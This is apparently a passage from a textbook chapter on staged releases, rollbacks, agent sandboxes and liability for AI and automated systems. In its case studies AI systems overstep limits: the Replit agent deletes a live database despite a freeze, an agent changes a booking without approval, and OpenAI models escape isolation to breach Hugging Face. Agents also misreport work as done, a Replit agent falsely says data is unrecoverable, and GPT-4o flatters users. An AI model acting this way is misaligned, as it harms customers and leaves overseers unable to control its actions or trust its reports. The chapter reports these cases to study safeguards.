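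A short road test is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where it operates. At that rate, a car has only a 17% chance of an injury crash in 50,000 miles, so a car no safer than a human driver would probably pass the test. Showing that a car has a lower rate than human drivers would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, it would take about 14 million. A 50,000-mile test can still expose a very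 unsafe car, since one with ten times the human rate would have an 85% chance of an injury crash.

A clean record is also evidence only about the version that produced it. Each daily version of Luo and colleagues' cooling program made at most 288 decisions, so a day without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Engineers can combine results from several days if they assume that each version behaves much like the last, but a canary is meant to test that assumption. For systems that keep learning while in use, staged release can therefore only supplement the limits and fallbacks that apply to every version.

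### Checking results every day

Daily checks make false positives more likely in a canary, as they do in an approval test. If engineers apply an ordinary 5% test ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% when the candidate is no worse than the baseline. They need a sequential test, such as Dejavu's gambler's account, because it stays valid however often they check.

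Suppose the baseline fails in 1% of cases and the company wants an alarm if the candidate fails in 2%. Each failure doubles the account, and each success reduces it by about 1%. If the candidate's true rate is 1%, the bet is fair:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 1

As in Dejavu, the account starts at $1, and setting the alarm at $20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the true failure rate is 2%, the account reaches $20 after about 830 cases on average, which is less than a day of the canary. But this bet is tuned to detect a doubling of the failure rate. If the true rate is 1.2%, the account tends to shrink, and the company would need a second account with smaller bets to detect the increase.

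The right alarm level depends on how much harm a failure would do. A false alarm in a canary release delays a useful update, while a missed fault harms people, so a hospital might stop at $5 and accept false alarms in up to 20% of good releases. For the worst outcomes, one case may justify stopping to investigate.

### The GPT-4o update

These calculations assume that engineers are counting the right kind of failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why checks before release did not stop the update.

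OpenAI trains such updates partly with RL. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality, general usefulness and abilities such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a kind of canary release, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more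 weight to the users' approval and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

A larger canary would probably not have changed the result. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between responses and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. The harm also developed too slowly for the test to show it. In its first statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To catch this kind of fault, a canary needs a measure of harm that is separate from the reward, for the same reason that safe learning methods count cost separately.

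OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had spread the release over two weeks, users would have had time to make the same complaints while far fewer people had the new version.

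OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launch and to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them, which could reveal problems that nobody thought to measure.

### Waymo's wider release

Engineers can widen a release by adding people, places or types of task separately, and Waymo does all three. In a new city, a specialist first sits behind the wheel, then employees ride without a specialist, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. Waymo opened its Houston and Dallas services to invited riders in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people had ridden in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas.

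Waymo started driverless service on freeways later than on city streets. In January 2024, it announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its employees (Waymo, 2024). Public riders gained access in November 2025. By then, employees and guests had covered millions of freeway miles, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). By November 2026, the company allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

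Waymo's driverless cars have had good results on city streets. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (about three, against 58). An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

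Waymo's comparison with human drivers is limited by the number of miles needed to measure rare events. The company does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistical test. Even a fleet with no fatal crashes in 271 million miles could rule out only rates above about one per 90 million miles, which is roughly the human rate. The figures also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair. If one version drove 20 million miles without a serious injury, its true rate could still be as high as one per 6.7 million miles, only modestly better than the human rate of about one per 4.8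 million.

The figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars were involved in 13 reported incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, changed its software, and brought the rides back gradually from late July. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes what followed. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.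 It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

A gradual return limits the damage if a repair has failed, but the failure also takes longer to find. Thirteen incidents in two months is about one every five days, so if freeway traffic had returned at once to its old level, 14 days without an incident would have been strong evidence of improvement. At a tenth of the old traffic, equally strong evidence would have required 140 days without an incident. The cars entered the closure near Burlingame about 100 days after the service began to return. Waymo has not published how much freeway traffic it had restored at each point, so this calculation is only an illustration.

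Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November incidents, so California acted on near misses. That is a sensible reason to stop, because dangerous errors are much more common than injuries and provide evidence sooner. Because Waymo had staged its service by road type, it had to withdraw only one part of it, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Waymo's software learns by trial and error. The company describes improving it through structured tests, simulation and public driving, and reviewing each new version before release. In these accounts, it does not say how much of the driving policy comes from RL or describe cars that change their own policy while carrying passengers. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence for releasing tested versions in stages, but weak evidence about systems that keep learning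 while in use.

### Full release

Once every case goes to the new policy, engineers lose their comparison group. If profits fall in the month after the discount company's full release, the cause may be the new policy, a competitor or the season. To help tell these apart, the company can keep a random 1% of customers on the old policy. Keeping a comparison group gets harder to justify as the evidence for the new policy improves, especially in medicine, where patients in that group would receive treatment their doctors believe is worse.

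Some effects also appear only at full scale. Giving a few customers Friday discounts won't change how everyone shops, but when all customers get them, people start to discuss the discounts and wait for Fridays to shop. In financial markets, a program that trades very large amounts changes the prices it is responding to, an effect that is almost absent when it trades small amounts.

### Knight Capital's rollback

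Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars after a faulty software installation on its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. The router followed fixed rules, so learning did not cause the failure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

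The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had once switched it on.

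Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked the work. The staged installation gave little protection because the orders that would use the new code only began to arrive on August 1, and they went to all eight servers at once.

Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

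While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the signal, which activated Power Peg on the old software, so those servers began sending faulty orders too. The old software had been harmless as long as nothing sent it that signal. Knight had restored the old software without restoring the old inputs, a combination that nobody had tested.

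Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer than a rollback, because a stop ends all new actions, while a rollback hands control to another policy that may also have faults. A stockbroker that stops trading loses business and upsets customers, but uncontrolled trading does far more harm. A car in a motorway lane has no equally simple option. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but exceeding it did not stop the trading, and the firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

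### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback changes only future decisions. Restoring the previous version of Knight's software could not have cancelled trades already completed with other firms. When a system can spend money quickly, engineers have to limit the loss in advance, for example by holding large payments for an hour or capping the system's total daily spending. A cap of $50,000 a day limits the loss from a fault to $100,000 if someone finds it within two days.

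Deleted data present a similar problem. Reinstalling last week's program does not bring back the customer records that this week's program erased. A company that backs up its data every night can recover most of them but may lose up to a day of orders. Marking records as deleted and erasing them 30 days later gives people time to notice a mistake, provided that the program cannot shorten the delay.

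Restoring an old policy does not restore people's earlier behaviour. Suppose the discount company withdraws its Friday offers after six months and returns to its old rule, which sends a discount to anyone who has not ordered for 60 days. Some customers have learned to wait for an offer, and the old rule now rewards this habit that the faulty policy created. The old rule's past results no longer predict how it will perform, so the company may need to test it again. Similarly, withdrawing the GPT-4o update could not reverse a decision that someone had already made with its encouragement.

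A system that keeps learning can also relearn a fault after a rollback. Imagine that the discount software retrains every night on the last 90 days of records, and that for the last 30 days an accounting error has recorded each discount as a profit. The company restores last month's policy in the afternoon. That night, the software retrains on the records, a third of which contain the error, and by morning it may be giving away discounts again.

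A system can learn from bad results if they are recorded correctly. Retraining on records that show the discounts lost money, for example, teaches it to avoid the mistake. Wrong rewards harm learning, as with the false profits or a thumbs-up for a flattering answer that did the user no good. To tell accurate records from wrong ones, engineers need to have stored which version made each decision, what information it had and how the reward was calculated. They can then pause the learning, restore the earlier policy, and correct or remove the affected records before the system trains again.

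## Practice environments and sandboxes for AI agents in business software

The discount company would have fewer faults to repair if its software made its early mistakes on a copy of the company's records. Developers now train and test many AI agents this way. An agent is a program in which a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that looks up or changes something in other software, such as "find booking" or "issue refund". A wrong refund on a copy costs nothing, and the developer can restore the original records in seconds, which isn't possible with a live company.

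### Practice and containment

Agents can practice in a simulator, and a good simulator produces results that carry over to the live system. A sandbox contains damage, so nothing an agent does in a good one should affect systems outside it.

An environment can be a simulator, a sandbox, or both. If a travel company copies its booking system and fills the copy with invented customers, the copy is a simulator, but it is not a sandbox if its "send email" tool is still connected to the real mail server. An agent that edits a real spreadsheet on an isolated computer is working in a sandbox but not a simulator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that limit the code a model can execute and the effects it can have on other systems.

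Isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system.

### How ThinkingBox works

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, released in August 2026, is an unusually well-documented practice environment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes 507 tasks at five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The tasks follow patterns from confidential records of real support work, but all the people and data are invented.

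Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. One attempt at this task works as follows:

1. The program loads the starting records into a private copy of the hotel's software. The booking has no special requests, and a support ticket is open.
2. The agent receives the guest's opening message, the company's policy and a set of tools. The message doesn't include the booking number.
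3. A second language model plays the guest. It knows the booking number and that the room should be away from lifts and ice machines, but it is supposed to give these details only when the agent asks.
4. The agent talks to the guest and calls tools until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit on the length of the conversation.
5. A checking program compares the final records with the correct ones and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
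6. The program deletes the copy, so the next attempt starts from the same records as this one.

A task can have several checks, and the reward multiplies their results:

reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

Each c is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so one failed check makes the whole reward 0. The agent gets no reward before the end and never sees the checks.

The main check computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole final database and compares it with the hash of the correct database. If a single field differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too, and the program then lists the differences between the databases. This catches changes anywhere in the records, including ones the agent did not mention, such as a duplicate ticket or a change to another guest's booking. The agent may look things up in any order and recover from its own errors, as long as the final records are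 right. *Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a benchmark that likewise compares the whole environment before and after a task to detect changes to unrelated records.

In 30 tasks, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, such as whether it said that a quiet room was not guaranteed. In the other 477, the message isn't graded, so an agent can pass while telling the customer something false.

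Checking the records can expose failures that someone reading only the conversation and the list of tool calls could easily take for successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, received no explicit error from its last tool call, and signalled in its final message that the work was done. In 43% of the failures, the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and in 25% a required change was missing.

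### One success and twenty in a row

The team ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The table sorts the 507 tasks by how often each of five models passed them.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
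| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5's success rate falls from 66.5% for a single success to 47.5% for twenty in a row, and Kimi-K3's falls from 57.4% to 17.6%. The 17.6% is an estimate that gives partial credit for near misses, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 of a task. By direct count, Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks, or 13.4%, all twenty times. Claude Opus 5's 47.5% matches its direct count.

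Claude Opus 5's score dropped from 66.5% to 47.5%, less than it would have if its failures had been spread evenly across tasks. With a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would pass a given task twenty times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Its score stayed higher because it always passed some tasks and always failed others. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved most of them inconsistently.

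A company could give Claude Opus 5 the kinds of request it handles consistently and send the rest to staff. The company could safely hand over few kinds of request to Kimi-K3, although a person who checks every result and can ask for another attempt might prefer Kimi-K3.

Success in one business is also a poor predictor of success in another. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of attempts at the online shop and 50% at the hotel company. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 69% at the shop and 8% at the car insurer.

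### What this means for a company with thousands of cases

Suppose a company receives 5,000 requests a week, with the same mix of difficulty as the benchmark, and gives them all to Claude Opus 5. About 1,675 would fail. If those failures resembled the average across the 12 models, about 1,100 would look finished in the transcript, and about 700 would include an unwanted change. Staff would find many of these failures only when a customer complained or arrived at the hotel.

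The company could instead hand over only the kinds of request that the model handled correctly in all 20 attempts, about 2,400 requests a week. But 20 successes are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The company could expect 24 failures a week if the true failure rate is 1%, and 120 if it is 5%. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show that the rate for one kind of request is below 1%. Real requests of the same kind also vary more than repeated attempts at one task.

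The cost of a failure also affects which model is cheapest. In November 2026, Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* estimated that each success costs 12.7 cents in computing with GPT-5.6 Sol and 27.6 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. These figures include the computing cost of failed attempts but not the harm they do. GPT-5.6 Sol fails about 0.62 times for every success, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.49 times. Claude Opus 5.5 is cheaper overall if the average failure does more than about $1.20 in harm. If each failure costs $20 in refunds and staff time, the total cost per success is about $12.40 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $10.10 with Claude Opus 5.5.

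In about 80% of failures, on average, the agent met a tool error, an unmet condition or a search that found nothing, and did not recover. In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. When the agent tried to grant it, the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. Policy required the agent to treat the upgrade as a new request, but it never resolved the error. The 80% is probably too high as a measure of causes, because Li and colleagues gave each failure one label and checked for tool problems first, so an attempt with both an unresolved tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool problem.

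### Where the practice copy differs from a real office

ThinkingBox's largest database has only 231 rows, and the car insurer's has 72. A real insurer might have millions of customers, many of whom share a name, so an agent that picks the right record out of 72 might do worse with a million. The tests also leave out any task with more than one defensible outcome, which may be where real staff need the most judgement.

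The simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones because they don't deliberately misremember details, change their minds or lose patience. But they sometimes invent things, despite instructions not to. Li and colleagues had two language models review 19,390 of the simulated replies, and the models flagged 6.3% as contradicting the available facts or adding an important claim without support. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate may be closer to 3%. Some of the agents' failures could therefore be caused by the simulated customers' errors.

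These limitations can make the scores too high or too low, so the scores are a rough guide to how an agent would do in a real office. A test by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gives a similar impression. It places agents in copies of business systems across eight areas, including staff support and customer service, and also grades the final state of the databases. When this version of the test launched in July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50%.

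Newer models have not clearly become more consistent. In Microsoft's November results, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average success rate of 67.2%, slightly above Claude Opus 5, but each passed 241 tasks all 20 times. The results included no Gemini or Claude Fable model, so they may understate what the best agents can do.

### Turning the checks into rewards

A check that returns 1 or 0 can serve directly as a reward. For the November study, Microsoft used this reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

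The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same task eight times and compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If three attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while five fail and earn 0, the average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

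The team therefore needed tasks that the model could pass some of the time. They had the model attempt each candidate task several times to estimate its chance of success, and kept the tasks where the estimate was roughly between 8% and 90%. This left 187 tasks, none from the benchmark. Training took 50 steps, each with 18 groups of eight attempts, or 7,200 attempts in all. The team replaced groups in which every attempt had the same result.

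This method needs failures, because the model learns only from groups of attempts that include at least one. Training for 50 steps of 18 groups therefore involves at least 900 failed attempts, and probably thousands. On a copy of the booking system, these failures used computing time, but on the live system they would have meant hundreds of wrong refunds, missing reservations and unauthorised changes. The company would also have had to put the same customer through the same request eight times.

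| Result on the 507 benchmark tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed all 20 times | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |
| Computing cost per success | $0.18 | $0.14 |
| Computing cost per task passed all 20 times | $24.36 | $8.00 |

The model became more consistent but did not solve a wider range of tasks. The costs exclude training, which used 24 specialised processors. Lighter training with the same kind of reward also improved two other models, raising one from 33% to 53% and a much smaller one from 6% to 13%.

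In one benchmark task, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it didn't change the booking or payments in any of 20 attempts. It passed 19 and failed one because it left out a label on a record.

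That last failure shows a weakness of the reward. A missing label and an unauthorised refund both score 0, so training doesn't discourage the expensive error more than the trivial one. A company could subtract more for worse errors, or count them separately and set a limit on them, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is. The reward also doesn't cover anything the checks leave out, so if most training tasks don't grade the final message, the model can learn to update the records correctly but explain the changes badly.

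The benchmark and the training environment share a general design and style of task. Microsoft has not measured whether the improvement carries over to unrelated work or to a live company.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Few agents have a record in both a practice environment and its live equivalent, but shopkeeping agents are a partial exception. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The company then worked with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to try the same kind of business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The real shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. In the first trial, in 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose products, set prices and answered customers by text message, while people restocked the shelves.

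The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that almost all customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it started again within days.

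Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so they were probably harder on it than ordinary customers would have been. But a simulator can easily miss such behaviour, because real customers keep inventing new tricks.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second trial in which the company used newer models, displayed what each item had cost, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. However, the agent was ready to accept a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

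The models, tools and instructions all changed between the trials, so it's unclear how much each change helped. The simulated and real shops also had different products and customers, so no one can measure the gap between them in dollars. The real shop did help improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that simulates a full year, draws on lessons from real deployments and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers.

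Andon Labs has since moved on to a larger shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. An agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers there, and human staff serve customers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The shop was still losing money in September (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

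The stakes of failure were fairly low in both shops. The worst loss in the office was a pile of metal cubes, and people kept control of the steps that could have done more harm. The office agent couldn't pay for goods, so a person had to approve each purchase. At Andon Market, people reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

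### A deleted company database

An agent with access to a live database can do much more damage in a few seconds. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission.

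The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. An agent's report on its own error can also be unreliable, which is another reason to check the records directly.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database and said this should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program would no longer be connected to the customer's real data. Masad also said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

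### Instructions and permissions

In both the database deletion and the hotel booking, the rule existed only as an instruction, and the agent had a tool that let it break the rule. Lemkin had announced a freeze, but the software still accepted commands to delete data. The hotel's policy required approval, but its booking tool changed the room without checking for it.

Unlike training, a permission makes the software block the action whatever the agent tries. If the booking tool had rejected any room change without a manager's approval code, the model would have made no unauthorised changes in its 20 attempts, even before training. Training brought the number down from 15 to zero, but 20 attempts can't rule out a failure rate of several percent. A permission also keeps working when the company switches models.

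The table applies the main safeguards to the hotel booking.

| Safeguard | How it would work for the hotel booking | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | The agent practises room changes on invented bookings | Faults that appear only with real customers and full-size databases |
| Read-only access | The agent looks up the booking and drafts the change for an employee to make | Leaks of private information, and bad drafts that the employee accepts |
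| Spending cap | The agent can refund up to $100 a case and $1,000 a day | Many small wrong refunds |
| Approval | The software holds the change until a manager agrees | Managers who agree without looking |
| Backup | Staff restore last night's bookings | Everything customers did since last night |
| Undo | The software keeps the old booking and can put it back | A suite that someone else has booked in the meantime |

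Read-only access is the strictest of these limits for a live system, but it removes most of the benefit because an employee still has to make every change. A company can relax it one tool at a time. It might let the agent add a special request to a booking, which staff can easily delete, while employees still handle refunds and cancellations. In ThinkingBox, the hotel agent has 28 tools that read records and only ten that change them, so sorting the tools by how much harm each could do would be quick.

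Approval takes staff time, so it works best for a small number of actions. If a manager had to spend two minutes on each of 5,000 weekly cases, approvals would take 167 hours a week. If only the 5% of cases with an expensive or irreversible step needed approval, the total would be about eight hours. Managers may also review each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, since people who approve hundreds of routine requests are likely to stop reading them.

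The approver also has to notice errors that the agent misses. In the second office trial, Anthropic added an AI manager to control the shopkeeper's spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so they were prone to many of the same mistakes. A human manager who sees only the agent's summary of a case may also miss errors, because the summary may repeat them. Approval is more useful when the screen shows the records and the exact change.

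Microsoft also recommends requiring human approval for changes that are hard to reverse and giving agents only the tools a job requires. It has not measured how much either precaution helps. A company could measure this by running the same tasks on a practice copy with and without each safeguard, then counting the unwanted changes and the tasks the agent could no longer finish.

A company can undo an AI agent's actions only within its own records. If an agent cancels a traveller's hotel suite by mistake, the booking software can restore the reservation if nobody else has taken the suite, but it can't withdraw an email that the traveller has read. Emails and refunds therefore need approval before they are sent, or a delay long enough for a check of the records to find a mistake.

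## Who pays for failures, and the rules on live testing

Safeguards cost money, even if only for two minutes of a manager's time. A company deciding how many to use will mostly compare that cost with what it expects to pay for failures, which may be much less than the harm its system causes.

Suppose a company can gain $300 by deploying a system that will make one error. The error does $1,000 of harm, but the company pays only $100 of that in refunds, and its customers bear the rest.

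| | Company | Customers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from deploying | +$300 | $0 | +$300 |
| Cost of the error | −$100 | −$900 | −$1,000 |
| Result | +$200 | −$900 | −$700 |

The company deploys because it ends up $200 ahead, although the company and its customers together lose $700. Economists call the $100 the private cost of the error and the $1,000 its social cost. A company that cares only about its own profit deploys when

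gain > share of the harm it pays × total harm

In this example, the company would keep deploying until its share of the cost of each failure rose to 30%. The same applies to experiments. In the earlier break-even calculation, testing a new offer on 100 customers paid for itself only if a failure cost less than $2,000. A company that bears a tenth of the cost of each failure would run that test even if a failure did $19,000 of harm.

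### Liability, insurance and reputation

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, raises the company's share of the cost. If the company had to compensate its customers in full, it would lose $700 by deploying, so it wouldn't deploy. But customers may not notice the harm, may be unable to prove what caused it, or may decide a claim isn't worth the trouble. If the company pays $1,000 for one error in five and nothing for the others, it expects to pay $200 per error and still deploys. Liability is therefore weakest against small losses spread over many people, such as those from a faulty discount policy.

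Proof is especially hard when a system keeps changing, because the version that did the harm may no longer exist. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product. Courts that apply it must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a customer whose only loss is financial can't claim under it.

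A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the owners can lose only their $1 million, so their expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the system earns $200,000 a year, they will run it. If the law required insurance for the full $50 million, an accurate premium would be at least $500,000 a year, so they wouldn't run it.

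Insurers would struggle to set that premium for a new system. After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the true failure rate could be anywhere up to about one in 1,000. If each failure costs $1 million, the right premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $1,000 per decision. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, unless the insurer charges less for a system with a good fallback or a tight spending cap.

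Concern for reputation deters failures only when people can see them and connect them to the company. ChatGPT's users noticed within days that GPT-4o had started flattering them, but a patient can't easily tell that a dose was slightly wrong. When a failure is visible, the company may lose more than the harm it caused. Waymo, for example, lost its freeway service over near misses. Knight Capital lost $460 million, but some of that presumably went to the traders on the other side of its orders, so the firm's loss was larger than the net loss to everyone combined.

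Liability can also keep useful systems off the market. Among 1,000 patients, a dosing program might prevent ten deaths that would have occurred under usual care and cause two others, saving eight lives overall. If its developer earned $2 million in fees and had to pay $3 million for each death the program caused, the developer would lose $4 million and wouldn't sell it. Under usual care, anyone involved would rarely have to pay damages for the ten deaths, because the doctors would have followed accepted practice.

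The United States faced this problem with vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits led several manufacturers to leave the market. In 1986 Congress created a scheme that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault, and a tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund for medical AI would keep the technology in use and still compensate the people it injures. But it would do little to make developers careful unless those with more claims paid more into it.

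### Four routes to live use

Liability applies after harm has occurred, but regulators can also set conditions that a company must meet before its system acts on real people. The table compares four sets of these conditions.

| Route | What the company must show first | Who may be exposed | Consent and limits | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU real-world test | A test plan that the authority approves | People who agree to take part, and bystanders | Informed consent, six months with one extension, decisions that people can reverse | Yes, within changes described in advance |
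| EU regulatory sandbox | A plan agreed with the authority | Nobody, or the participants in a supervised real-world test | As above, but the authority may lift the time limit | Yes, within changes described in advance |
| EU trading algorithms | Tests away from the live market, and approval by a designated person | Anyone who trades in the same market | No consent, but preset limits on orders and positions | Yes, with new tests after each material change |
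| US medical software with a change plan | Evidence for the device and a plan for its later changes | Patients treated with the device | No separate consent to updates, which must follow the plan | Yes, within the plan |

### Which systems the AI Act covers

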